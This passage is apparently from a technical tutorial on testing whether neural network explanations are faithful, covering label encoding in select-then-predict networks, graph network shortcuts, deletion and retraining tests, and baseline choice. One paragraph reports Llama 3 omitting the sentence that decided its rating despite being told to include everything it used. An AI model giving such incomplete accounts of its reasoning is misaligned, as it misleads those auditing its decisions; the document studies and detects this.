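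The argument for calling these explanations faithful is that a predictor can't use a value it never receives, however opaque it is inside. So changing an unselected feature can't affect the answer as long as the selection stays the same. Networks that compute their own weights lack this property, as the earlier loan example showed.

The selection can change from case to case, however, because the selector receives the whole input and its choice can depend on anything in it. Suppose the lender's selector learns to pick the application date when the applicant has too much debt, and the name of the branch office otherwise. The predictor can then refuse everyone whose date it receives and approve everyone else. The network may be perfectly accurate, but its explanation for each refusal would be the application date, when the actual reason was the applicant's debt.

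In label encoding, the selector determines the label and signals it through which features it selects, so the predictor can ignore the features' values. The training objective doesn't discourage this, because it rewards accurate answers from few features. Since the two networks train together, the predictor learns any code the selector starts to use.

### Reading a digit from one pixel

Jethani and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training L2X to select a single pixel from each MNIST image of a handwritten digit. The predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary network that received the whole image. The brightness of one pixel gives very little information about the digit. But the selector can encode the digit in the position of the pixel it selects, because an MNIST image has 784 pixels and only ten positions are needed to represent the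 ten digits.

They also proved that the objective favours such solutions. Their first lemma covers tasks in which the input fully determines the answer and there are at least as many features as classes. If the penalty rises with every extra feature, the best solution never selects more than one feature for an input. The selector can classify the input itself and reserve one feature for each class. Accuracy is then perfect, so selecting a second feature would increase the penalty without improving accuracy. An empty selection can also represent a class. A related result covers uncertain answers, where different combinations of features can represent different sets of probabilities.

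The second lemma concerns features that only determine which other features are used, which Jethani and colleagues call control flow features. Their example is a patient with chest pain. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines which scan is informative. If the level is abnormal, images of the heart help predict whether the patient will die. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the appropriate scan and pass on only that scan. The type of scan already indicates whether the level was abnormal, so including troponin would add to the penalty without improving the prediction.

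This failure is harder to notice than the one-pixel code because the selected scan is relevant. A doctor would see a sensible explanation but learn nothing about the test that determined which scan mattered.

Both lemmas describe the best possible solution to the training objective, which real training may not reach. In experiments on artificial data, L2X and INVASE did sometimes select the branching feature, apparently because training was incomplete or because L2X could select more features than it needed.

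### Training on random selections

A predictor can learn a code only if the selections it trains on depend on the answer. Jethani and colleagues designed a test, EVAL-X, that removes this dependence by training a separate evaluator on inputs in which each feature is randomly masked with 50% probability. The pattern of masks then contains no information about the answer, so the evaluator has to use the values that remain. This meets the condition that Covert and colleagues set for training with missing features.

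The tester then gives the evaluator the features that the original selector picked. If these features contain real evidence, the evaluator should do about as well as the original predictor. If the evaluator is much less accurate, the original predictor was probably relying on a code. An evaluator trained on the selections would be no use because it could learn the same code, as Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) point out in *Don't be fooled*.

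REAL-X builds the same idea into the network. Its predictor trains only on random selections of features, while its selector learns to pick the features that help that predictor most, with a penalty for each feature picked. Since the predictor never trains on the selector's choices, it can't learn to read the label from which features were picked. To check that this made the difference, Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which trains in the same way except that its predictor learns from the selector's choices.

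| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor on MNIST | Accuracy of the EVAL-X evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The evaluator did little better than guessing when given the pixels L2X selected. For each method, the researchers chose the setting that used the fewest features while keeping accuracy within 5% of the ordinary network's. This rule makes sense if the goal is short explanations, but it also favours encoding, because a code needs so few features.

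On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, all four predictors were at least 73% accurate. When the evaluator was given the inputs selected by L2X, INVASE or BASE-X, it was right only 52% to 54% of the time, close to chance. Two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 of the X-rays and almost always put REAL-X's first.

The artificial data had eleven features, and the eleventh determined which of two formulas produced the label. REAL-X selected this feature every time, while the other methods selected it between 24% and 62% of the time. Up to 11% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 3% for INVASE. Including an extra irrelevant feature seems acceptable if it avoids hiding a relevant one.

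### What EVAL-X misses

In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) found that REAL-X itself can hide a branching feature and that EVAL-X may give the result a better score. Their simplest example has three fair coins, *a*, *b* and *c*, each with the value 0 or 1. The label has a 90% chance of matching *a* when *c* is 1, and a 90% chance of matching *b* when *c* is 0. Suppose an explanation may contain only one coin, and the selector shows *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0.

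Someone who knows only the value of a should expect the label to match it with a probability of ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7. But if the selector has picked a, the probability is 0.9, because the choice reveals c. Puli and colleagues turn this gap into a definition. An explanation encodes if, for some selections,

P(answer | selected values, which features were selected) ≠ P(answer | selected values)

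The EVAL-X evaluator predicts that the label matches whichever coin it receives. It is right 90% of the time with this explanation, but only 70% of the time with one that always shows a and so encodes nothing. EVAL-X therefore ranks the explanation that hides c higher.

Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. In this example, however, reaching that score requires selecting both coin c and the coin it points to, which the size limit doesn't allow. When they restricted REAL-X to one feature, it left out the branching feature on at least 80% of their simulated inputs. It did the same on every image in another test, where a coloured patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label. REAL-X had done well on the 2021 data because it could select as many features as it needed. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*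 (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) also shows that explanations that encode the label can score well on EVAL-X.

Puli and colleagues' own test, STRIPE-X, starts from the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty for any information that the selection adds beyond the selected values. If the penalty is large enough, an encoding explanation gets a lower score than a non-encoding one. Measuring this information requires another trained classifier, and if that classifier is inaccurate, the test may give a good explanation a low score.

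One test of STRIPE-X used Llama 3, a language model, which rated short film reviews and selected the words behind each rating. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another. Some reviews then told the reader to swap the two adjectives. In over 70% of cases, Llama 3 selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied, even though it was instructed to include everything it had used.

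Auditors can also use EVAL-X and STRIPE-X with two different targets. Training the evaluator on the true labels tests whether the selected features predict those labels. But a network may rely on something that has little to do with the true labels. Puli and colleagues explain that an auditor who wants to detect this should train the evaluator on the model's own predictions instead.

### Graph networks and the green node

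Some networks take graphs as input. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Many self-explaining graph networks follow the select-then-predict design. An extractor gives each node a relevance score between 0 and 1, the high-scoring nodes form the explanation, and a classifier predicts from them.

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, raised early doubts about such networks. They tested three designs on four datasets and compared each explanation with a random part of the graph of the same size. A version of one design, PIGNN, did well on a set of molecules. Keeping only the explanation changed whether the prediction was correct for 7% of molecules, compared with 20% for random parts. On a set of artificial graphs, which the same network classified perfectly, the figures were 59% and 50%, so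 its explanations did worse than random parts. PIGNN matches graphs to prototypes, and the researchers suspected that information is lost when it translates a match back into nodes. They left the causes of unfaithful explanations in other designs for later work.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, identified one cause that applies to networks with an extractor. Their main example uses graphs made up of red and blue nodes, and the task is to tell whether there are more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which have no bearing on the answer. The extractor could learn this rule:

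- If there are at least as many red nodes as blue, select the green node.
- If there are more blue nodes, select the violet node.

The classifier outputs "no" when it receives the green node and "yes" when it receives the violet one. The network is always right, but its explanation for every "no" is a green node that appears in every graph. Swapping the two colours would give an equally accurate network with the opposite explanations.

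In a graph with 60 red and 40 blue nodes, a faithful explanation must include 40 red nodes to guarantee a "no" whatever happens to the other nodes. The green node alone leads the classifier to the same answer, and the training penalty favors smaller explanations.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that this can happen in five published designs. They assume that, for each class, one node appears in every graph, like the green and violet nodes here, and that the extractor gives only the lowest or highest possible score. The extractor and classifier can then reach the lowest possible training loss by using only these nodes as a code.

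The proof is easiest to follow for a design called SMGNN. Its loss is the sum of the classification error, λ₁ times the average relevance score, and a term that is zero when every score is exactly 0 or 1. With the colour code, the error and the last term are both zero, and only one of the |V| nodes has a score of 1, so the loss is λ₁/|V|. No explanation with at least one node can have a lower loss. A more general version of the theorem covers larger pieces of a graph that need not appear in every example. An uninformative piece that is no larger than the real reason can achieve an equal or lower loss.

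The theorem shows that such a solution exists, but not that training will find it. Azzolin and colleagues also found that developers can train these networks to show a chosen explanation without losing much accuracy.

### Why older tests accept the green node

Deletion tests ought to expose a network that explains its answers with an irrelevant node. Yet the graph with 60 red and 40 blue nodes passes several of them:

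- Delete everything except the green node. There are now zero red and zero blue nodes, a tie, so the extractor selects green again and the answer stays "no". The green node appears to be sufficient.
- Delete edges at random. The numbers of red and blue nodes stay the same, and so does the answer.
- Delete the green node. The classifier receives neither of the nodes it knows, and its output moves to 0.5. The green node appears to be necessary.

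To find out how often this happens, Azzolin and colleagues collected explanations they knew were false and ran each test with 50 altered graphs per explanation. On three networks for the red and blue graphs, the test that keeps only the explanation rejected between 12% and 32% of the false explanations. The test that deletes random edges rejected at most 11%. On molecules, the test that deletes the explanation rejected about 5%.

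Each of these tests makes only one type of change, so a false explanation can survive if the network doesn't react to that type. The researchers' Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) allows many more. It keeps the explanation R, removes any combination of the other nodes and edges from the graph G, and runs the whole network again, including the extractor:

EST(R, G) = max over R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G of d( g(e(G)), g(e(G′)) )

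Here e is the extractor, g is the classifier and d measures the difference between two outputs. The test looks for the remaining graph G′ that changes the output most. For the green node, removing 30 of the 60 red nodes puts blue nodes in the majority. The extractor then switches to violet, and the answer becomes "yes" although the green node is still there.

EST rejected between 94% and 100% of the known-false explanations for molecules and for graphs made from MNIST digits. It rejected only 48% to 49% for the red and blue graphs, probably because random deletions rarely reverse a large majority. On these graphs, an older test based on counterfactuals did about as well as EST for one of the three networks. Allowing more trials raised EST's rejection rate to about 65%, while the other tests improved little or levelled off at about 17%.

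### Explanations after ordinary training

The researchers then trained three designs in the usual way, with settings that encouraged small explanations, and applied EST. The table shows some of the results. In the digit graphs, each node is a small patch of similar pixels.

| Data | Network | Accuracy | Explanations rejected by EST | What the explanations tended to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit |
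| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
| Red and blue nodes | DIR | 98.0% | 70.2% | Green and violet nodes |
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet nodes |
| Sentiment of short texts | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | The whole text |
| Sentiment of short texts | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | Punctuation and common words |
| Sentiment of short texts | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |

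GSAT and SMGNN are both designed to explain their own predictions, but neither design is reliably better. On the same digits, almost all of GSAT's explanations were acceptable and almost none of SMGNN's were. However, SMGNN picked sensible words in texts, while 59% of GSAT's explanations were rejected on the red and blue graphs, despite its perfect accuracy there. A team can't infer from its network's architecture, or from good results on another dataset, that the network's explanations are faithful.

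GSAT's perfect score on the texts shows a limit of EST. An explanation that includes the whole input always passes, because there is nothing left to remove. More generally, EST can't detect redundancy, where an explanation contains the real reason along with features that didn't affect the prediction.

It can also reject good explanations, because a graph may no longer resemble the training data after much of it has been deleted. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider approving a false explanation worse than rejecting a good one. Users have to inspect the explanations to find out which rejections are correct, as the researchers did for the right-hand column of the table.

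The test is also incomplete, because it can try only a tiny share of the possible removals. If a graph has 100 nodes outside the explanation, there are more than 10³⁰ ways to remove some of them. The standard setting checks each explanation with 50 extra runs of the network, and even if none of those runs changes the answer, removing a different combination of nodes might.

### Proposed remedies

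Training on random selections helped REAL-X, but it doesn't transfer easily to graphs. Deleting enough red nodes from a graph with a red majority changes the correct answer to "more blue", but the training label is still "more red". Unlike a masked pixel, a deleted node leaves no sign that anything is missing.

For text, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) added a third network that tries to predict the answer from the words the selector left out. The selector is trained to make this difficult. If it selected only a comma, the third network could predict the answer from the evidence in the rest of the review, so training pushes the selector to include that evidence. Azzolin and colleagues point out that this also encourages longer explanations with redundant words. When they forced DIR, which uses a similar safeguard, to give very small explanations,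 it still selected punctuation and green and violet nodes.

In *FR* (Liu and colleagues, 2022), the selector and predictor share the part of the network that reads the text, so both process it in the same way. This may make codes less likely but doesn't prevent them. GSAT also shares its network in this way, and EST rejected most of GSAT's explanations on the red and blue graphs.

For some tasks, no short selection of inputs can be faithful. The rule "there are more red nodes than blue" is a brief and complete reason, but highlighting a few nodes can't express it. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) combine a self-explaining graph network with a second component that extracts simple rules, and train the model to balance the two. On the tasks they tested, it performed as well as or better than widely used self-explaining networks.

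### Checks before relying on a selection

The simplest check is to compare the network's accuracy with the size of its explanations. If it can recognise a digit from one pixel, the choice of pixel almost certainly encodes the answer. Builders can also train the network several times from different random starting points. If the network selects the green node to signal "no" in one run and "yes" in another, the node is part of a code.

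The next step is to train an evaluator to predict the network's outputs from randomly masked inputs, then give it the selected features. If the evaluator does well on complete inputs, a large drop in accuracy on the selected features suggests encoding. This test can miss a hidden branching feature, so builders should also measure, as STRIPE-X does, whether knowing which features were selected helps predict the answer once their values are known.

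Tests that alter the unselected part of the input must rerun the selector, because the predictor alone will always give the same answer for the same selected features, whether or not those features are the reason for it. Builders should increase the number of trials until the rejection rate levels off. They should report that rate with the average explanation size and the result for random selections of the same size, because a network can get a perfect score by selecting everything.

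Training the same design on artificial data with known correct explanations also helps. The data should include a feature that only determines which branch applies, and irrelevant features that appear in every input. If the selector omits the branching feature or picks irrelevant ones, the size penalty may be too strong. The builder can then weaken the penalty or train the predictor on random selections before trying the design on real cases.

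## Testing an explanation by removing features

A lender can run deletion tests on any explanation that scores or highlights features, whether the network itself or a post-hoc tool produced it. If the explanation gives unpaid debts a large score, removing the debts from the application should change the output a lot. A test has five steps:

1. Choose the unit to remove, such as a column of a table, a word or a patch of an image. Removing a single pixel rarely changes anything, so testers of image networks usually remove pixels in groups.
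2. Choose the baseline that will replace it.
3. Remove the unit and rerun the whole network, including any part that selects features or sets weights.
4. Record the change in the output, usually the drop in the logit or probability of the class the network originally predicted.
5. Compare that change with the attribution.

### Comparing scores with measured drops

Single deletion removes one feature at a time and restores it before removing the next. Suppose a network computes a logit for refusing a loan, and its explanation scores four features (the numbers are invented):

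| Feature | Attribution | Drop in logit when removed | Rank by attribution | Rank by drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Debt | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2 | 1 |
| Recent applications | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Income | −0.5 | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

Income has a negative drop because removing it raises the logit for refusal. The two rankings differ only in the order of missed payments and debt. Spearman's rank correlation measures their agreement from the differences d between the ranks of the n features:

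ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8

A perfect match scores 1 and a reversed order scores −1. With four features, a score of 0.8 is weak evidence, because a random ranking scores at least that high one time in six (4 of the 24 possible orderings). Testers therefore average the scores over many inputs and compare the result with that of random attributions.

Rank correlation also ignores the size of the scores. Doubling every attribution in the table would leave it at 0.8. Infidelity, one of the measures that Sarpong and Commey review, does depend on size:

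infidelity = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of attributions, I is the change to the input, and E averages over the changes the tester makes. If each feature counts as 1 when present and 0 when removed, I·φ is the total attribution of the removed features, and infidelity is the mean squared gap between that total and the actual drop in the output. Lower infidelity is better. For the four single deletions, infidelity is 0.25, and doubling the attributions raises it to 1.53.

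### Removing features in order

Incremental deletion removes the feature with the highest score, then the next highest, without restoring any. Insertion starts with every feature at its baseline value and puts the features back in the same order. If the explanation is good, the output should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

If the loan network adds up the effects of its features, deleting them in the order of their attributions lowers the logit by a total of 1.6, 3.5, 3.7 and 3.3 after one, two, three and four deletions. These four drops average 3.0, compared with 3.1 for the best possible order and an average of 2.1 for a random order. By this measure the explanation is nearly perfect, because swapping missed payments and debt changes only the first drop.

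DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced two widely used scores for highlighted text in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Let m(x) be the probability of the class the model predicted for the full text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the evidence should hurt the prediction. Sufficiency should be low, because the evidence alone should preserve it. The earlier film-review network, which needs only one of the words "awful" and "boring" to call a review negative, gives these scores for a review with both:

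| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "awful" | 0 | 0 |
| "awful" and "boring" | 0.96 | 0 |
| "the" | 0 | 0.96 |

Highlighting only "awful" gets the best possible sufficiency and the same comprehensiveness as highlighting "the". Neither score is enough on its own.

Many methods give every word a score instead of highlighting a few. ERASER then treats the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words as highlighted in turn, and averages the results:

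(1 / (|B| + 1)) × Σₖ [m(x) − m(x without rₖ)]

Here B is the set of five bins, rₖ contains the words up to and including bin k, and k runs from 0 to |B|. Averaged sufficiency is computed the same way.

On film reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random scores. Attention weights matched the words people had marked more closely than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280), so they were the more plausible explanation but the less faithful one by this test. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, attention's sufficiency was 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random scores, where lower is better.

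DeYoung and colleagues ran these tests only on models that score words. They considered select-then-predict networks faithful by construction, provided the selector and predictor are independent, and measured only how well these networks agreed with people. The later work on label encoding shows that such networks need testing too.

### Two features that can replace each other

Deleting one feature at a time fails when features can substitute for each other, as "awful" and "boring" do in the film review. Suppose a network outputs max(a, b), the larger of its two inputs, with a = b = 1 and a baseline of 0. Removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

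The choice of which inputs to remove also affects which explanation gets the best infidelity score. A fair attribution gives each input 0.5. If the tester only removes one input at a time, this attribution has an infidelity of 0.25, while an attribution of zero for both inputs has a perfect 0. If the tester also removes the pair, as often as each single input, the fair attribution scores 0.17 and the zeros score 0.33. An attribution of ⅓ for each input then has the best score, 0.11, although it doesn't add up to the total change.

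Testing every pair soon takes a lot of computation, since a text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs, and three words may also be able to substitute for one another. Recomputing the attributions after each removal takes less. Once a is removed, removing b changes the output from 1 to 0, so b moves to the top of the list and is removed next.

### Retraining after removal

If a network fails on a photograph with most of its pixels greyed out, the reason may be the missing information or the unfamiliar appearance. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) separated these two causes by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. The accuracy of a network trained on unaltered photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network of the same design reached 63.53% when they trained it from scratch on the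 altered photographs. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore contained most of the necessary information, and the first network failed mainly because the altered images were unfamiliar.

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", ranks the pixels in every training and test image by attribution and replaces a share of the highest-ranked ones with the average colour. It then trains five new networks on the altered images and measures their accuracy. If the attribution method is good, removing the pixels it ranks highest should lower accuracy more than removing random pixels. On three collections of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine attributions from many noisy copies of an image, did much better.

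But ROAR tests newly trained networks rather than the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues demonstrated the method on data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer. They removed the other twelve first, the worst possible order. The original linear model's accuracy soon fell, while retrained models lost no accuracy until the informative features began to disappear. Hooker and colleagues count this in ROAR's favour. However, the same random noise affects all 16 features, and a linear model fitted to such data normally uses the twelve uninformative features to subtract that noise. The original model did rely on them, so at least part of its drop in accuracy came from losing features it used. ROAR measures how much accuracy a new network loses when trained without certain features, which can differ from how much the original network relied on them.

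ROAR can also give misleading results when features are redundant. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a model relies on "great", a faithful attribution ranks that word first. But when "great" is removed, a retrained model can use "really liked" and stay accurate, so the attribution looks unfaithful. Their Recursive ROAR recomputes the attributions after each round of removal and retraining. On medical records with a lot of repetition, gradient attributions passed Recursive ROAR but not the original test. Across eight datasets and two kinds of model, no attribution method was consistently the most faithful.

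The shape of the removed area also affects the result. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph without using any network to choose the pixels. Retrained networks were 71% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28% accurate when they formed a single rectangle. Accuracy was lower with the rectangle because it can hide a whole bird, while scattered holes are easy to fill in from their surroundings.

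This suggested that blurring an attribution map would improve its ROAR score by making the removed areas more compact. It did so in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring uses only the map and so can't add information about the network. Song and colleagues also prove that a worthless explanation can get a better score than an informative one. In their example, there are two coins, and the correct label always equals the first. Half the networks rely on the first coin and half on the second. If an explanation correctly names the coin each network relies on, removing the named coin leaves the label readable half the time. A rule that always names the first coin reveals nothing about any network, but it gets a better ROAR score because removing that coin hides the label every time.

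*H-Sets* (2026), which looks for interactions between features in image classifiers, uses a test called ROAD that needs less computation. ROAD fills removed pixels with noisy linear estimates, which keeps the images closer to the training data and avoids retraining. But Song and colleagues found the same bias in ROAD, where blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

### Preparing the network for missing inputs

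Designers can avoid repeated retraining by training the network to handle missing inputs from the start. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, did this with RoBERTa, a language model originally trained to fill in masked words. Training for such models usually masks 12% or 15% of tokens, whereas a deletion test may mask all of them. Ordinary fine-tuning for a task such as sentiment classification can also make a model lose its ability to handle masked tokens.

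Their fine-tuning leaves half of each batch of texts intact and masks a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in each of the other texts. Across 16 datasets, this did not reduce accuracy on intact texts, although training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. When every token was masked, models fine-tuned this way did about as well as always guessing the most common class, while ordinary fine-tuned models did worse.

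They also checked whether texts masked according to an explanation were still in-distribution for the model, since removing the most important words is different from removing random ones. A statistical test compared the model's internal values for these texts with those for randomly masked validation texts. Only the models trained with masking passed consistently. Passing is evidence that the inputs are in-distribution, but not proof, because the test can miss a difference.

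The faithfulness test masks the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, recomputes the scores, masks another 10%, and so on until none are left. It measures the area between the accuracy curve and the curve for random masking. On film-review sentences, the area was 12.2 for plain gradients, 31.8 for integrated gradients, and 51.6 for removing one word at a time. A search for the masking order that does the most damage scored 56.4. Multiplying each input by its gradient scored −3.7, worse than random.

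Unlike ROAR, this test examines the same model that people will use, and it takes little enough compute to apply to a single prediction. However, the search's high score is weak evidence by itself, because the search optimises the quantity that the test measures. Removing one word at a time also has an advantage, because it uses the same mask as the test. Testing both methods with a different baseline would be a useful check. Steerling-8B's mask token is a similarly familiar way to remove words.

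If enough real inputs share a feature, testers don't need artificial ones, as with the zebra pictures in the savannah example. Dasgupta and colleagues also define a score called consistency, the share of inputs with a given explanation that get the same prediction. Testers can estimate it only if multiple inputs share an explanation.

### Training a network to output a sufficient subset

Masked fine-tuning makes explanations easier to test, but it doesn't produce them. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train a network to output a small set of features that is enough for its prediction. They prove that finding the smallest such set after training is NP-complete even with a single fixed baseline, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

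Their method, sufficient subset training, gives the network two outputs. One is the usual prediction. The other is a score between 0 and 1 for each feature, and features that score at least 0.5 form the subset S. During training, the network processes every example twice, once in full and once with the features outside S replaced. Training minimises

L_pred + λL_faith + ξL_card

L_pred is the usual prediction error, L_faith penalises a different answer on the second pass, and L_card is the sum of the feature scores, which keeps S small. Without L_card, the network could select every feature.

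Whether a subset of features S counts as sufficient depends on the values that replace the features outside it. These can be a fixed baseline, random values, or the most damaging values an attack can find within a small range around the originals. The table shows results for the attack version on ImageNet, where pixels outside S could change by up to 0.12. The other three methods start with an ordinary trained network and search for a sufficient subset.

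| Method | Pixels in the explanation | Explanations that withstood the attack | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 20.29% | 88.94% | 119 seconds |
| SIS | 0.15% | 77.32% | 262 seconds |
| Gradient search | 78.97% | 90.92% | 267 seconds |
| Sufficient subset training | 0.46% | 80.88% | 0.0001 seconds |

The new method is about a million times faster because it produces the explanation along with the prediction. Two other methods had higher pass rates, but they needed far more pixels. Accuracy fell by 4.7% on ImageNet and by less than 1% on two text datasets. On long film reviews, the network selected 29% of the tokens, and the prediction stayed the same in 98% of cases when the mask replaced the rest.

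The attack test gives limited evidence that the selected pixels matter. When pixels can change by only 0.12, the object usually remains visible, and a network trained to withstand such changes may keep its answer whichever pixels are held fixed. Testing random selections of the same size would show how much the choice of pixels matters. The post-hoc methods were also applied to ordinary networks that had not been trained on such altered inputs, so the comparison with them partly measures differences in training.

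A sufficient subset may not be the reason for the prediction. The first pass uses the whole input, so the network doesn't have to base its answer on the subset. When Bassan and colleagues reduced the penalty on subset size almost to zero on handwritten digits, the network selected about half the pixels. They think this half was arbitrary, left over from the random starting values, but probably still sufficient.

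At the other extreme, a version trained with random replacement values selected only 0.65% of the pixels, about five per digit, and kept its prediction 99% of the time. Because the network trains on its own selections, it could learn to encode its prediction in the positions of those pixels, as L2X did with one pixel. An evaluator trained on random masks, as in EVAL-X, could check for this.

### Baselines that favour one method

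The choice of baseline can determine which attribution method scores best. Take the linear model f = x₁ + 3x₂ with x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 1. Replacing x₁ with zero changes the output by 6 and replacing x₂ changes it by 3, so x₁ matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to x₁ changes the output by 0.5 on average and adding it to x₂ changes it by 1.5, so x₂ matters more. Multiplying each input by its gradient ranks x₁ first, while the gradient alone ranks x₂ first. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result for linear models. Integrated gradients and occlusion are among the methods with the best possible deletion score when the baseline is zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad are the best methods when it is uniform noise.

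They also found that, in an ImageNet network, the ranking of more than 15 attribution methods under deletion changed greatly with the baseline. Rankings under insertion were more stable, but this was because methods scored well mostly by quickly making the image look normal again. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of baseline values, and on average 80% of the score came from images unlike the training data.

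Picard and colleagues tested 11 baselines, the content used to replace removed parts of an image, and found none that both removed information well and kept images close to the training data. Filling the gaps with realistic content doesn't solve this. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a program that repaints the missing background will put the snow back. Picard and colleagues generate a baseline image that makes the network's last hidden layer output values close to zero. This image offered a better compromise between the two goals than the existing baselines, but every network needs its own.

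Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the baseline a fault only if researchers hide which baseline they chose or present the result as the only correct attribution. They also cite research in which an attribution method that ranked first on one faithfulness measure often ranked last on another. They recommend using several measures and reporting where the measures disagree.

### Misreading the scores

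An important feature can look irrelevant when the network is very confident. Suppose removing a feature lowers a logit by 3. If the logit falls from 10 to 7, the probability drops from 0.99995 to 0.9991, which most testers would ignore. If it falls from 1 to −2, the probability drops from 0.73 to 0.12. Recording the logits avoids this problem, but it doesn't help when the network can use one feature in place of another.

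Faithfulness scores also differ in whether higher or lower is better. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) uses two faithfulness measures. Faithfulness Estimate compares attributions with changes in the prediction and runs from −1 to 1, where higher is better. Selectivity removes features in order of importance and runs from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

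| Score | Better when |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness in ERASER | High |
| Sufficiency in ERASER | Low |
| Sufficiency as Dasgupta and colleagues define it | High |
| Area under the insertion curve | High |
| Area under the deletion curve | Low |
| Accuracy after removal in ROAR | Low |
| Infidelity | Low |

A recent paper gets the direction of its own score wrong. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited explanations from models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar. They replace the k highest-ranked features with their averages and compute

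Fₖ(x) = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / (|f(x)| + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the removal changes nothing, the fraction is 0 and the fidelity is 1. If it wipes out the prediction, the fidelity is about 0. The formula therefore gives its best score to features that the model ignores. The paper's text claims the reverse, that a value near 1 means the removal "noticeably shifts the prediction".

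The mistake affects the paper's conclusions. For a neural network explained with LIME, removing the top three features gave a fidelity of 0.984, which means the prediction changed by only about 1.6%. Ralinirina and colleagues take this score as proof that the three features were important. Removing the top three features according to SHAP gave 0.839, a change of about 16%, so by this measure SHAP's features mattered about ten times as much as LIME's.

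The paper then averages fidelity with a stability score to get a "Trust Score", which is 0.812 for LIME and 0.729 for SHAP on this network. Replacing fidelity with one minus fidelity reverses the order, to about 0.43 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP.

For XGBoost, a model made of decision trees, fidelity was about 0.62 whether the researchers removed 3 features or 82 of the 83. They attribute this to the model's extreme confidence. The result would also fit a model that relies on only a few features, if both tools ranked all of them in their top three, because removing the others would then make no further difference. In that case, the constant fidelity would be a good result for the explanations. Removing three random features would help distinguish the two possibilities, since it should have little effect if the model relies on only a few.

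Testers can catch a reversed score by first trying it on a model whose workings they know. If the model is f = x₁, an explanation that names x₁ should score better than one that names x₂.

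## Adding counterfactuals to a self-explaining network

The loan applicant with a logit of 0.4 was only 0.1 short of approval. Deletion tests don't show how to close that gap. Setting income to zero shows how much income helped, and setting late payments to zero describes someone who has never paid late. The applicant needs to know what small change would lead to approval, and a counterfactual search looks for one directly.

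### Searching for the nearest approved application

Training adjusts a network's weights w until its outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues turn this around by keeping w fixed and adjusting the input. To bring the output for an input x to a target y′, their search solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f_w(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and d measures how far the new input x′ is from the original. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. It runs from several random starting points because a single run can get stuck, and the different end points can serve as alternative counterfactuals. For the distance they suggest

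d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median distance of feature k from its own median in the data. A change of £1,000 therefore counts for little if incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squared ones, also tends to leave most features unchanged.

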